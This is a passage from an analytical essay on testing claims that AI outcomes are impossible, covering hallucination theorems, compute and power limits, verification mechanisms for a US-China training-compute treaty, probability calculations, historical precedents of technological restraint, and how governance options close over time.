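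Even within the formal world, infinitely many errors can be too rare to matter. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) accept the theorem but prove that the probability of hallucination can still be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Suppose that users ask the first question on a list with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/4, and so on, halving each time. A model that fails on every question after the twentieth fails on infinitely many, but users would meet a failure only about once in a million questions. Suzuki, He and colleagues assume, chiefly, enough good training data and some advance knowledge of how long the inputs will be. They show that Xu and colleagues' theorem doesn't explain practical failures, but they don't show that developers can easily prevent those failures, because the training data required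 could be far more than anyone has.

Xu and colleagues also concede two exceptions. Their theorem covers models trained only on pairs of questions and answers, so it doesn't apply to a model that looks facts up in a database. A model can also avoid hallucinating by never answering.

Kalai and colleagues build on that second possibility. A program with a database of answers and a calculator could respond to the questions it covers and say "I don't know" to everything else. It would have limited use, but it would never hallucinate, which refutes the claim that "all language models must hallucinate".

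They do prove that hallucination is to be expected in base models, which have learned to imitate a large body of text but have had no further training. Their argument compares producing valid statements with the easier task of recognising them. In simplified form, the bound is

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

The misclassification rate is how often the model, used as a judge, fails to separate valid statements from errors. V and E are the sets of valid and erroneous statements, and |V| / |E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between the probabilities the model assigns and the frequencies in its training data. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a base model should get at least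 about 20% of birthdays wrong.

The important premise here is calibration. Standard early training pushes δ towards zero, and errors follow. Later training need not keep δ small, so the bound doesn't make hallucination inevitable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination persists largely because of how developers grade models. On most tests a correct answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If an answer has a 30% chance of being correct, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and abstaining earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for each error, guessing would average 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, and abstaining would score better. Grading is a soft constraint because it is a convention that people can change.

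The two papers contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. Xu and colleagues show that no model trained only on examples can answer every question correctly whatever the truth is. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work by Kalai and colleagues, likewise says that accuracy will never reach 100%, because some questions are unanswerable, but denies that hallucination is inevitable. People who retell these findings can easily lose the distinction between imperfect accuracy and inevitable hallucination. Illinois Tech's *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, a university library guide, tells students that "LLM hallucinations are inevitable" and lists Kalai and colleagues among its sources.

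### Physical and resource limits

Some impossibility arguments rest on an analogy to physics. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy compares permanent control of a superintelligent AI to a perpetual motion machine. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the premises of his argument from a podcast interview. On their reconstruction, a guarantee of permanent safety would require enormously complex software to stay free of bugs for a century or more, and formal verification, the mathematical checking of software, can never reach complete certainty. Unlike perpetual motion, which thermodynamics rules out, a program that behaves well would break no law of physics. The argument therefore depends on its premises about software, and these count more against guaranteeing success than against achieving it, just as many bridges stand for a hundred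 years although no engineer could guarantee that they would.

Resource limits are easier to measure. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that training runs could reach about 2 × 10²⁹ arithmetic operations (FLOP) by the end of the decade. That would be a jump from the models of 2024 about as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. Electric power would probably run short first, followed by the capacity to make chips. Delays in passing data between chips would set a higher limit of 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² FLOP, unless engineers changed how they connect the chips or train models on them.

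These figures can rule out a given amount of computation by a given date. If they are right, a training run of 10³³ FLOP will not be feasible in 2030. Ruling out a capability also requires the premise that it needs more computation than is feasible. Suppose a forecaster thinks that a capability would take 10³⁰ FLOP with present methods, five times the feasible amount. That estimate supports the claim that developers will not achieve it by 2030 through scaling alone. But if researchers halved the requirement every year, it would fall below the feasible amount in less than two and a half years.

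Inputs can have substitutes too. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, published in September 2025, projects that the largest models of 2030 will take 1,000 times the computation of the largest models at the time, along with gigawatts of power and hundreds of billions of dollars. It projects that finding enough data will be difficult but surmountable, because developers can add images, video and computer-generated text. A calculation of when human-written text will run out therefore doesn't by itself show that progress must end then.

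The length of a training run is another example. According to Epoch AI's *Longest training run*, developers of frontier language models have lengthened their runs by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, and runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. On that trend, runs will reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. This could slow the growth of training computation but need not stop it, because developers can also use more chips. Twice as many chips can do roughly as much work in nine months as the original number could in eighteen.

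A limit on the number of chips would also leave room for growth in computing power, because chips can become more powerful. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that Broadcom, which supplies the AI chips known as TPUs, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Their total computing power doubled, so the average chip was about 21% more powerful. *Data Insights* also puts the doubling time of new AI computing capacity worldwide at nine months. If that continued for three years, quarterly sales of capacity would be 16 times as large, though neither the trend nor the limits that might end it are guaranteed.

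Construction time is often the firmest of these constraints over a year or two, but it varies widely. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives one to two years as typical for a cluster like Colossus, which xAI used to train Grok 3. xAI finished Colossus in 122 days, so a forecaster who had treated one year as the minimum would have wrongly ruled that out. Meta's much larger Hyperion data centre has a lead time of four to five years, and a forecaster who took 122 days as the norm would expect it years too soon.

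### Records of failure

A record of failure is evidence about the methods that people have tried. It is weak evidence about other methods unless somebody can explain why those would fail for the same reason. Kalai and colleagues asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in each of ten trials it answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. All ten failures came from one model with one weakness, handling text in chunks of several letters, so they were not ten independent tests of language models. DeepSeek-R1, from the same company, writes out its reasoning before answering. It spelled the word letter by letter and got the count right.

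Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, offered an explanation of that kind in talks in 2023. Language models generate text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is

(1 − e)ⁿ

If the error rate e is one in a thousand per token and an answer is 10,000 tokens long, the probability of a correct answer is about 1 in 22,000. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends on the assumption that errors are irrecoverable. If the model catches and corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate falls to one in 100,000 and the probability of a correct answer rises to about 90%.

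Long mathematical proofs are a good test because one uncorrected error can ruin them. In March 2025, *Proof or Bluff?* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues) reported that nearly all the leading models tested scored below 5% on that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. It concluded that "current" models were inadequate for rigorous mathematical reasoning. That July, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical research problems that had long been open.

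These results are strong evidence against LeCun's premise that errors accumulate without correction. His defenders could say that training models to reason at length was the redesign he called for, though such models still produce one token at a time. Petrov and colleagues were not wrong, because they limited their claim to the models of the day. Repeating their claim without the word "current" would be a mistake.

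Other exclusions have held. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus predicted at the start of 2025 that hallucinations would remain a problem for generative AI that year. In September Kalai and colleagues still found them in the latest models; when they asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation, none got it right. Xu and colleagues had argued in 2024 that larger models and more data would not be enough to eliminate hallucination, and that had held too. Both exclusions are narrower than "language models can never be reliable". Marcus's covers a single year, and the one from Xu and colleagues leaves open other remedies, such as databases.

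A success rate calculated from a handful of cases like these would be misleading, because people remember a confident "never" that failed within months and forget the dull exclusions that proved correct. Many of the boldest claims also remain unresolved, and some may be impossible to resolve as worded. Bui (2025) argues in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* that AGI cannot emerge from current neural network paradigms at any scale. The argument draws partly on the Chinese Room, John Searle's thought experiment about a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese symbols without understanding them. If Searle is right, such a system lacks understanding, but it might still be able to perform the tasks expected of AGI.

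Whether Bui's claim proves correct will therefore depend on what "AGI" means. Sarma and colleagues define it mainly as the ability to do most economically valuable work. They also cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, a gap of 69 years between two goals that sound alike. "Current paradigms" also needs a definition. Without one, a defender of the claim could say that any system that achieves AGI no longer belongs to the current paradigms.

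The claim by van Rooij and colleagues has a similar problem, because it leaves no agreed test that an AI could pass. They write that anyone who thinks an AI is very human-like is not testing it critically enough. The mathematical results don't refute this claim, since a machine can prove theorems without behaving like a person. For the same reason, the claim doesn't show whether AI will do a mathematician's job.

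### Checking a technical exclusion

1. **Scope.** Write down which methods and tasks the theorem, limit or record covers, and check that the system in question is among them. Keep any conjecture that accompanies a theorem separate from it.
2. **Idealisations.** List the ways in which the model differs from the world, and note whether each makes the task easier or harder. A proof of difficulty gives a lower bound only if none of them makes the task harder.
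3. **Alternative routes.** Consider whether developers could reach the same goal with a different design, a more efficient method, an outside tool or permission to abstain.
4. **The goal.** Compare the goal as the claim first stated it with the goal that people now use to judge it. Critics can raise the standard after a success, and developers can lower it to announce one.

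## Assessing a governance path in advance

Although a theorem can settle a technical question permanently, nobody can prove that two governments will never sign a treaty, so people who assess a governance path in advance spend most of their effort estimating probabilities. They can rule the path out only if some step it needs has no real chance of happening by the stated date. A sensible order is to list the constraints, rate the components, ask experts, combine the estimates and compare the result with past cases.

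Suppose the path is one where the United States and China keep every AI training run on their territory below an agreed amount of computation from the end of 2030, under a treaty with mutual inspection.

### Listing the constraints

A useful list labels each constraint hard or soft and names what could change it. For the training limit, it might begin like this:

| Constraint | Hard or soft | What could change it |
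|---|---|---|
| Signals cannot travel faster than light | Hard | Nothing |
| AI chips have no tamper-proof meters to count their computation | Probably hard for 2030, soft for later dates | Several years of engineering |
| Neither country admits the other's inspectors to its data centres | Soft | An agreement on access |
| The US Senate approves treaties by a two-thirds vote | Soft | Enough votes, or an agreement in another legal form |
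| Governments fear giving a rival control over their chips | Soft | Shared control, or inspection without remote control |
| Developers need less computation each year for the same result | Soft, but worsening | Regular cuts to the limit |

Inspectors can use the speed of light to check roughly where a chip is. As Ansari (2026) explains in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, trusted servers can send a chip a coded question and time the reply. A chip that replies within a thousandth of a second must be within about 150 kilometres of the server, because light could not make a longer round trip in that time.

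The entry on meters depends on the date. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop meters, and that it would take another four years to get enough metered chips into use. Counting from April 2026, when Ansari's paper appeared, enough metered chips would be in use between late 2031 and early 2034. If the estimate is right, a treaty that relies on meters cannot work by the end of 2030, but one that relies on inspectors might. The estimate could prove too long, as the typical construction time did for xAI's Colossus, so an assessor should label this constraint "probably hard" and record the estimate with it.

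The treaty would gradually weaken as training came to need less computation. Ansari reports in *Beyond Training* (2026) that the training computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by roughly a factor of three a year. Over four years it would fall by a factor of 81, so a limit of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ to keep the same capability out of reach. The negotiators could write such reductions into the treaty, but each one would subject more companies and data centres to the limit and give more people a reason to oppose the treaty.

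### Rating the components

The treaty would need several parts, such as a register of chips and a way to tell a large training run from other computing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, rate the feasibility of such parts as High, Medium or Low. "High" means they know of no major technological hurdle. "Medium" means the part needs some innovation that fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year. "Low" means the part is either a very difficult technological project or particularly intractable politically. They rate a register of chip owners and locations High, and expect it to take less than a year to design and set up.

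For all these ratings, Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They also assume that governments with that much will could easily supply the thousands of people many of the mechanisms would need. They call these "very optimistic assumptions", describe the ratings as quick and preliminary, and have low confidence in most of them.

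A High rating is therefore an estimate of how likely only one part of the treaty is to succeed, given a determined attempt. A Low rating is harder to use because it covers both technical difficulty and political resistance, so a reader can't tell whether researchers or diplomats should work on the problem. Ansari separates the two in at least one case. Remote disablement, which would let an authority switch off chips from afar, is rated "requires R&D" for its technology and "speculative" for its politics, because many states would refuse to let a foreign government have that power over their chips.

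Ansari's two taxonomies each rate twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. The hardware taxonomy mainly covers ways to track chips and control training, while *Beyond Training* covers inference, which is the running of a finished model. Ansari calls the two scales identical, but their definitions differ:

| Scher and Thiergart | Ansari on hardware | Ansari on inference |
|---|---|---|
| High: no major technological hurdle known | Currently deployable: working prototypes or production systems exist | Currently deployable: a major provider already uses the underlying technology |
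| Medium: under 200 experts for a year | Near-term: needs engineering but no basic research | Near-term: needs integration or scaling up, about 2 to 3 years |
| Low: very difficult, or politically intractable | Requires R&D: plausible, but no working prototype | Requires R&D: key components missing, about 5 to 10 years |
| (no fourth level) | Speculative: no clear route to building it | Speculative: an academic concept only |

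The rows match only roughly, so nobody should add up "currently deployable" mechanisms across the columns. In the inference taxonomy, the label means the underlying technology is on the market, and Ansari warns that this does not make it good enough for governance.

In the hardware taxonomy, the mechanisms that a treaty most needs are the least mature. They include on-chip meters, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches built into chips. Of the 20 inference mechanisms, 15 already have a commercial basis, which is encouraging for a national regulator dealing with ordinary users. But Ansari finds that 17 of the 20 are inadequate against a state that runs the models itself, and the other three give only partial protection. Most of them depend on an honest operator, and a state can run models on its own machines without an outside company watching. The commercial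 basis therefore has little bearing on a treaty between the United States and China, because the party most likely to cheat would be a state.

The same caution applies to software that recognises training runs from power use and network traffic. Ansari reports that it is 95% accurate when operators cooperate, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. Anyone rating feasibility should therefore always specify what kind of opponent they are assuming.

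Ratings also depend on who gives them. For *Beyond Training*, a second person independently rated seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreeing with Ansari on five and rating the other two one level more cautiously. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.74 when larger disagreements counted more and 0.53 when all disagreements counted equally. Neither figure is precise, because only seven mechanisms were compared. Scher and Thiergart report no such check, so a difference of one level between two of their mechanisms should carry little weight.

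A treaty can still work when one part gets a low rating, if another part can do the same job. Scher and Thiergart stress that physical access can often replace missing technology. Inspectors could visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras without waiting for new hardware. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now, though it takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. The assessor should judge the path by its best workable combination of parts.

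### Asking experts

Ratings of equipment do not show whether anybody will adopt it. To judge adoption, an assessor can ask people who know the institutions. The Delphi method surveys experts in rounds. They answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then revise their own. A variant called the Policy Delphi aims to bring out disagreements about a policy instead of producing a consensus.

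In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) used a Policy Delphi to study European AI governance. They invited 203 experts in April 2024. Twenty-two answered the first round and 19 the second. Twelve of them answered both, so 29 people took part in all. Most were academics, policymakers or staff of think tanks and other non-governmental organisations. Only two people from industry answered the first round and one the second.

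In the first round, the experts rated eight statements from 1 to 5 for both probability and desirability. One statement was that robust instruments of global AI governance would exist by the end of the decade. About 86% rated this desirable or very desirable, but only about 28%, or six people, thought it likely or very likely. While 48% favoured severe safety restrictions on larger AI models within a few years, 82% were neutral about the likelihood or thought them unlikely. By contrast, 81% thought it likely that AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, and nobody thought this desirable.

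Asking the two questions separately is the best feature of the design because it lets experts express hope for a treaty without inflating their forecasts. Otherwise, someone who wants a treaty may overrate its chances, and someone who fears one may call it impossible.

However, the 28% is a share of experts, and it is easy to misread as a 28% chance. If all 22 experts had put the chance of global governance at 40% and therefore ticked "unlikely", the share answering "likely" would have been 0%. An assessor who needs a probability should therefore ask experts for one. With so few respondents, one changed answer also moves the share by four or five percentage points.

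Ojanen and colleagues describe the desirable policies as seeming "less probable and feasible", although their scale measured only probability. To separate unwillingness from inability, researchers could also ask how likely the governments are to make a serious attempt by 2028, and how likely such an attempt would be to succeed.

The survey also departed from the usual Delphi procedure. The organisers did not return the detailed first-round results for revision, new experts joined in the second round, and that round asked different questions. The experts therefore never revised their probabilities after hearing each other's reasons. The probabilities also date from spring 2024, so they are a poor guide to 2030 for anyone writing in December 2026.

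### Combining the steps

By this stage the assessor has estimates for separate steps and needs one for the whole path. The training limit might need five:

1. Both governments open serious negotiations.
2. They agree on a text.
3. Both countries ratify it.
4. The inspectors can detect a large breach.
5. Both sides still comply at the end of 2030.

Suppose an expert gives each step a 60% chance. If the steps are independent, the chance that all five happen is

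0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08

or about 8%. But the steps are unlikely to be independent. Governments that care enough to open serious negotiations will probably also work harder on the text and on ratification. The correct formula therefore uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones have happened:

P(all five) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

If those chances are 60%, 80%, 80%, 90% and 90%, the result is

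0.6 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.31

or about 31%, four times as high.

An expert could hold both sets of estimates without contradiction. Imagine an even chance that political will turns out strong or weak. With strong will each step has a 90% chance, and with weak will only 30%. Taken alone, each step then has a 60% chance, because that is the average of 90% and 30%. But the chance of all five is

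0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.3⁵ ≈ 0.30

Multiplying five separate figures of 60% would have missed this, because it assumes that governments' political will at one step is unrelated to their will at the next. Success at the first step is evidence of strong political will, which makes success at the remaining steps more likely.

Multiplication can mislead in another way, because the answer depends on how finely someone divides the path. Twenty steps at 90% each give only 12%, and an opponent of any plan can usually think of twenty steps. Some of them will overlap, and others will have substitutes. The result also covers only one route. If a separate set of national laws had an independent 20% chance of producing the same limit, and the treaty had a 31% chance, the chance of getting the limit by one route or the other would be

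1 − 0.69 × 0.80 ≈ 0.45

A low figure for the treaty is therefore no proof that the limit itself is out of reach.

Conditional estimates have the opposite weakness. To estimate the fifth step, an expert has to imagine a world in which four difficult things have already gone well, and a smooth story can make the next success seem almost automatic. If all five conditional chances were ten points too high, correcting them would halve the answer:

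0.5 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.16

An earlier success can also make a later one less likely. The two governments might agree on a text because they had dropped the intrusive inspections, in which case agreement would lower the chance that inspectors could detect a breach. Scher and Thiergart's ratings assume great political will, so they belong in the calculation only after the step at which the governments acquire it.

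An assessor should do the calculation both ways and explain why the results differ. Neither 8% nor 31% is low enough to rule the treaty out. To call it "infeasible", the assessor should be able to name at least one step whose chance of success is close to zero.

### Comparing with precedents

All these estimates come from the details of the case, an approach psychologists call the inside view. The outside view starts from a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate. The obvious cases here are technologies that people could have developed but held back.

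Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) collects many examples of technologies that were abandoned or left unused. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union abandoned radiological "death dust" weapons. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early computer network. Edward Teller's planned bomb, 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, was never built. The reasons included cost, bureaucratic infighting, treaty commitments and fear of the risks. Mechanised sawmills went unused in England for centuries because people wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

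Maas argues that people underestimate how often restraint happens, because new weapons and broken treaties are more memorable than machines that nobody built. Observers may also assume that an abandoned technology never worked, even when its sponsors stopped for political reasons.

The research organisation AI Impacts uses a stricter definition. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looks for cases in which somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because it would harm others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, contains three cases that its researchers have investigated (geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers) and 11 that they consider plausible.

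AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* puts the possible benefit of geoengineering at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year, for a cost of $1 billion to $10 billion. It also gives the main reason for doubt, which is that nobody knows who could have captured those gains. A company can't charge everyone who benefits from a cooler climate, so it may have had little temptation to pursue geoengineering.

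These collections show that people sometimes hold back a valuable technology, but not how often. The researchers looked for cases of restraint, so their lists leave out the technologies that nobody held back. The rate of restraint would be 47% if the 14 cases came from 30 tempting technologies, but under 0.5% if they came from 3,000.

One of Maas's examples does have a known total: states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. How to read this record depends on whether the claim is about one state or all of them, because the reference class has to match the agent in the claim. The record supports the claim that one state could give up a powerful weapon, but it counts against the claim that every state could, since several kept going.

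#### Does AI resemble these cases?

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) argue in *The future of AI is already written* that societies can restrain a technology when a substitute works about as well. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas, whereas nuclear weapons had no substitute and many countries built them. Barnett and colleagues conclude that efforts to prevent a technology will fail if it offers quick and overwhelming advantages, as they expect AI to. They have a commercial interest in that conclusion because they run Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, but their argument still needs an answer.

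They accept human cloning as a real counterexample but give it little weight, because it would take decades to bring a competitive advantage. The blogger natezsharpe argues for restraint in *What if we just…didn't build AGI?* but also thinks that the slow payoff made cloning easier to give up. Cloning is more useful as a warning about forecasts. In *the myth of technological inevitability*, davekarpf recalls that between 1997 and 2002 the magazine *WIRED* regularly presented human cloning as the future and told readers to get used to it.

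The rule about substitutes is plausible, but somebody has to apply it before the outcome is known. Otherwise people can always find afterwards that a restrained technology had a substitute or a slow payoff, and no case could count against the rule. Barnett and colleagues also concede that delaying a technology or regulating its use may be possible. That concession matters for the training limit, which would have to be in force at the end of 2030 but need not be permanent. Drago replies to them in *Technocalvinism* that people can steer technology by developing some kinds before others, which is also a more modest aim than prevention.

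People on the other side also admit many differences. Maas notes that restraint was easier when profit from a technology was distant and uncertain, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. In 2022 Maas judged these features absent or weaker in AI. Public dislike, at least, can change within a few years, so an assessor should measure it again. natezsharpe adds that the incentives to build AI may be far larger than those in earlier cases, that the same chips serve harmless and dangerous projects, and that many of the successful agreements date from an unusually favourable period between 1963 and 1975.

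The same precedent can also support opposite conclusions. In the 1990s the United States classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) counts these controls as a failure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty, cites the government's classification of cryptography as a precedent for restricting research, and says the rules limited private development and use until 1996. Both can be right, because the rules delayed the spread of encryption but did not prevent it. Whether the episode counts as a success depends on how long the restrictions on the new path would need to last.

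#### What an empty record proves

Suppose the assessor finds 20 serious attempts to limit technologies of great commercial and military value by treaty, and all 20 failed. These failures alone would not show that such treaties are impossible.

If each attempt had a chance p of success, the probability of 20 failures in a row would be (1 − p)²⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so bad a record would occur only 5% of the time:

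(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14

At 95% confidence, an unbroken record of 20 failures is still compatible with a chance of success as high as about 14% per attempt. Dividing 3 by the number of cases approximates this upper bound and gives 15% here. To bring the bound below 5%, the assessor would need 59 failures and no successes. The best estimate for 20 failures is lower than the bound. Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, gives 1/22, or about 5%.

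The calculation assumes that the cases are independent and equally likely to succeed. If the 20 failures all came from a few episodes of Cold War rivalry, they might be worth only five independent cases, and the bound would rise to 45%. The chance of success may also vary over time. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), new technologies can briefly make ambitious proposals politically viable, as happened just after the Second World War, although most of those proposals failed. An average over those periods and quieter years could then be wrong for both.

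The bound is still a useful check on the earlier arithmetic. An 8% chance for the treaty is compatible with 20 failures, but 31% is well above the bound. An assessor who prefers 31% has to explain what the United States and China would have that the earlier negotiators lacked.

### Joining the inside and outside views

Research on climate policy has the most developed method for settling such a conflict. In *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways* (2020), Jessica Jewell and Aleh Cherp considered whether it was too late to keep global warming below 1.5°C. They broke the question into what is feasible, when and where, and for whom. They then compared the economic and political costs of each action the target required with the capacity of governments and other actors to bear them. They argued that assessments focused on benefits and motivation confuse what is desirable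 with what is feasible.

They were pessimistic about 1.5°C but did not call stabilising the climate impossible. They wrote that the evidence was unsystematic but indicated that the costs were too high for the capacities available where action was needed. They thought costs might fall and capacities might grow, but probably not in time to avoid exceeding 1.5°C, at least temporarily.

Jewell and Cherp's *The feasibility of climate action* (2023) describes "feasibility spaces". The analyst finds reference cases for a proposed action, then measures their outcomes and the characteristics that probably affected them. Plotting the cases and the proposal on one chart shows whether anybody has done something similar in similar conditions. For example, *Prospects for powering past coal* (2019), by Jewell, Cherp and two colleagues, compares members of the Powering Past Coal Alliance, whose governments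 promise to phase out coal power, with non-members. The members used less coal and had older power plants and more transparent governments. A promise from a similar country would have precedents, while one from a country with many new coal plants would have few.

A rough version for AI could compare how much value people gave up with how easily others could detect a breach. Most of the entries below draw on accounts of the cases by natezsharpe and AI Impacts.

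| Case | Value given up | Detecting a breach | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests in the atmosphere, from 1963 | Little, since underground tests could continue | Easy | The superpowers moved their tests underground |
| Biological weapons, from 1975 | Little, since other weapons worked better | Hard | A strong norm, but with secret Soviet violations |
| Nuclear power, in some countries | Up to tens of billions of dollars a year | Easy | National bans or costly regulation |
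| Export of strong encryption, 1990s | Large commercial sales | Hard | Restrictions gave way within years |
| Training limit by the end of 2030 | Very large, both commercial and military | Hard without inspectors | Unknown |

The training limit is closest to encryption, which is a bad sign. Effective inspections might improve its chances by making it more like nuclear power, where, as AI Impacts notes, outsiders can tell early on that somebody is building a plant. A data centre training an AI model may look the same from outside as one updating a search engine.

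The demand for a specific action, place and actor applies equally to AI, as does the comparison of costs with capacities, but measurement is harder. Climate researchers have decades of figures for coal use in many countries, in the same units, whereas the table above has only four precedents and its entries are matters of judgement. Partial success also counts for less with AI. Every coal plant that closes cuts emissions whatever other countries do, but AI Impacts raises the possibility that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, in which case a treaty that stopped nine out of ten developers might still fail.

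For now, an AI feasibility space can show when a proposal has no close precedent and which of its features would have to change. It cannot give a reliable percentage chance of success, and a proposal outside the range of past cases is untested, not necessarily infeasible.

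## Dating the claim: paths that were open and then closed

Ansari cites an estimate that getting enough on-chip meters into use would take between five and a half and eight years, too long for a treaty that has to work by the end of 2030. On that estimate, the latest possible start date was between the end of 2022 and the middle of 2025. If the work would have taken as long in 2021 as it would now, this path was open in 2021 and had closed by 2026 because nobody had started.

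A verdict of impossibility therefore needs two dates, one for when the agents would start and one for when the outcome is due:

last start date = deadline − shortest time needed

If the deadline is the end of 2035, the last start date for the meters falls between the end of 2027 and the middle of 2030, so the path is open again. A claim made in December 2026 that it is too late for metered chips is therefore correct only for the first deadline.

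### How early choices close off alternatives

People can also close a path by what they build and get used to. Economists call a process path-dependent when distant events, including accidents, still influence its outcome. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) illustrates this definition with the typewriter keyboard. The standard railway gauge is another example. George Stephenson copied it from horse-drawn coal tramways near Newcastle. According to Puffert's *Path Dependence*, over half the world's railway routes now use it, although engineers have usually preferred broader track. It persisted because each new line had to connect with the lines already there.

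Lock-in is the point at which one option's lead sustains itself. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models two competing technologies, each of which becomes worth one point more for every ten people who adopt it. Some newcomers prefer technology A by two points, and the rest prefer B by two points. While the totals are close, everybody picks their favourite. Once A is more than 20 adopters ahead, its popularity outweighs the two points, and even people who prefer B choose A. Which technology wins depends on who happens to arrive first, and the path to a world that uses B is open until A's lead passes 20.

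The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that people with foresight can avoid a bad lock-in. For example, the owner of a better technology could sell it below cost until it caught on. Puffert replies that foresight is usually poor when a technology is new. Both points matter to a forecaster, because lock-in is a soft constraint whose strength depends on the agent. A railway gains little by changing its gauge alone, but connected railways could change together if they could agree and pay for it.

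### Fifteen ways to lose an option

Peter Barnett (2026) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) applies this kind of thinking to government control of AI in *The Closing Window*. (He is not the Barnett who helps run Mechanize.) Governments preserve the option to restrain AI as long as they could still impose sufficient restrictions if they came to think frontier development was unacceptably dangerous. This is a claim about how likely governments would be to succeed if they tried.

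Under the restraint Barnett has in mind, governments would ban training runs above a set amount of computation, move all large groups of AI chips into monitored data centres, track new chips, restrict research that would undermine the limit, and let rivals verify all of this. He lists 15 developments, in four groups, that could put such a regime out of reach, and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

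| Group | Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new production | Defeat of chip monitoring |
| Training limits | Continued algorithmic progress; new methods, or gains from running models for longer | Training spread over many small sites; failure of research restrictions | |
| Dangerous models | Developing one; releasing one; releasing one that can run without human help | | |
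| Politics | | Dependence on AI and public support for it; geopolitical change | Influence of AI companies; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Five of the 15 items are almost impossible to reverse, six are difficult and four are reversible. The first five are all knowledge or software, and people cannot unlearn knowledge or reliably withdraw software once it has spread. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it, and nobody has a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone. Three of the four reversible items are political. The Soviet Union and the United States accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep distrust, so a refusal today need not be permanent.

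The ratings describe how hard it is to undo a development, not whether restraint is still possible. An irreversible development may leave the path open. For example, a published method that halves the computation needed for some capability can never be unpublished, but a limit with enough margin would still hold. A refusal of inspections is reversible, but it closes the path for as long as it lasts. It can also do permanent damage in that time. Barnett lists refusal among eight developments that may directly lead to a catastrophically dangerous model.

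Even if all 15 happened, they would rule out only the strict regime. Barnett grants that his analysis may not apply to weaker forms of governance, such as legal liability or reporting rules.

### How long a training limit lasts

Algorithmic progress is the easiest of the 15 to put numbers on. Suppose a treaty forbids training runs above some limit, and a dangerous capability currently needs 100 times that much computation. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, the capability fits under the limit after

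t = ln 100 / ln r years

Barnett cites estimates of r from 3 to 60. At 3 the limit lasts about 4.2 years, and at 60 about 1.1 years.

The two ends of that range measure different things. The figure of 3 covers the main training stage of models from 2012 to 2023. The figure of 60 comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), which covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes later stages of training. It is a weighted average across capability levels, and the median in the same analysis is 16. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a central estimate of 6, within a range from 1 to 50, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

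| Yearly fall in the computation needed | Source of the figure | Years until the capability fits |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | Low end of Epoch AI's interval | 6.6 |
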